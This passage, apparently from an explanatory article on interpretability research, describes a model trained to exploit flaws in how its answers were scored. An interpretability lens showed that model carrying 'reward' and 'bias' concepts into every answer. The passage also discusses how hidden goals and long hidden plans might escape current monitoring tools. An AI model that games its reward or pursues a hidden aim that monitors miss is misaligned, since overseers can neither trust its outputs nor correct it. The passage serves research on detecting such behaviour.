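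A model can carry such an aim all the time. Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to a model trained, like the one Lindsey and colleagues studied, to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" at the start of the model's answers to every kind of prompt they tried, even "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared in the same model without this training. A standing aim could shape a long series of actions even if the model looked only one step ahead each time.

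A long hidden plan would be harder to monitor with current tools. Hanna and Ameisen note that few open transcoders exist for large models, and that a hidden goal may influence behaviour without producing a single revealing word that researchers could trace a circuit from. They suggest tracing back from a broader action instead, such as a refusal or a particular recommendation. The Jacobian lens works on larger models, but it can identify only concepts that fit into a single token. It may also miss habits, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that these could include well-practised misbehaviour. When Sonnet was continuing a Spanish passage, swapping "Spanish" for "French" in its hidden states changed its answers to questions about the language, but it kept writing fluent Spanish.
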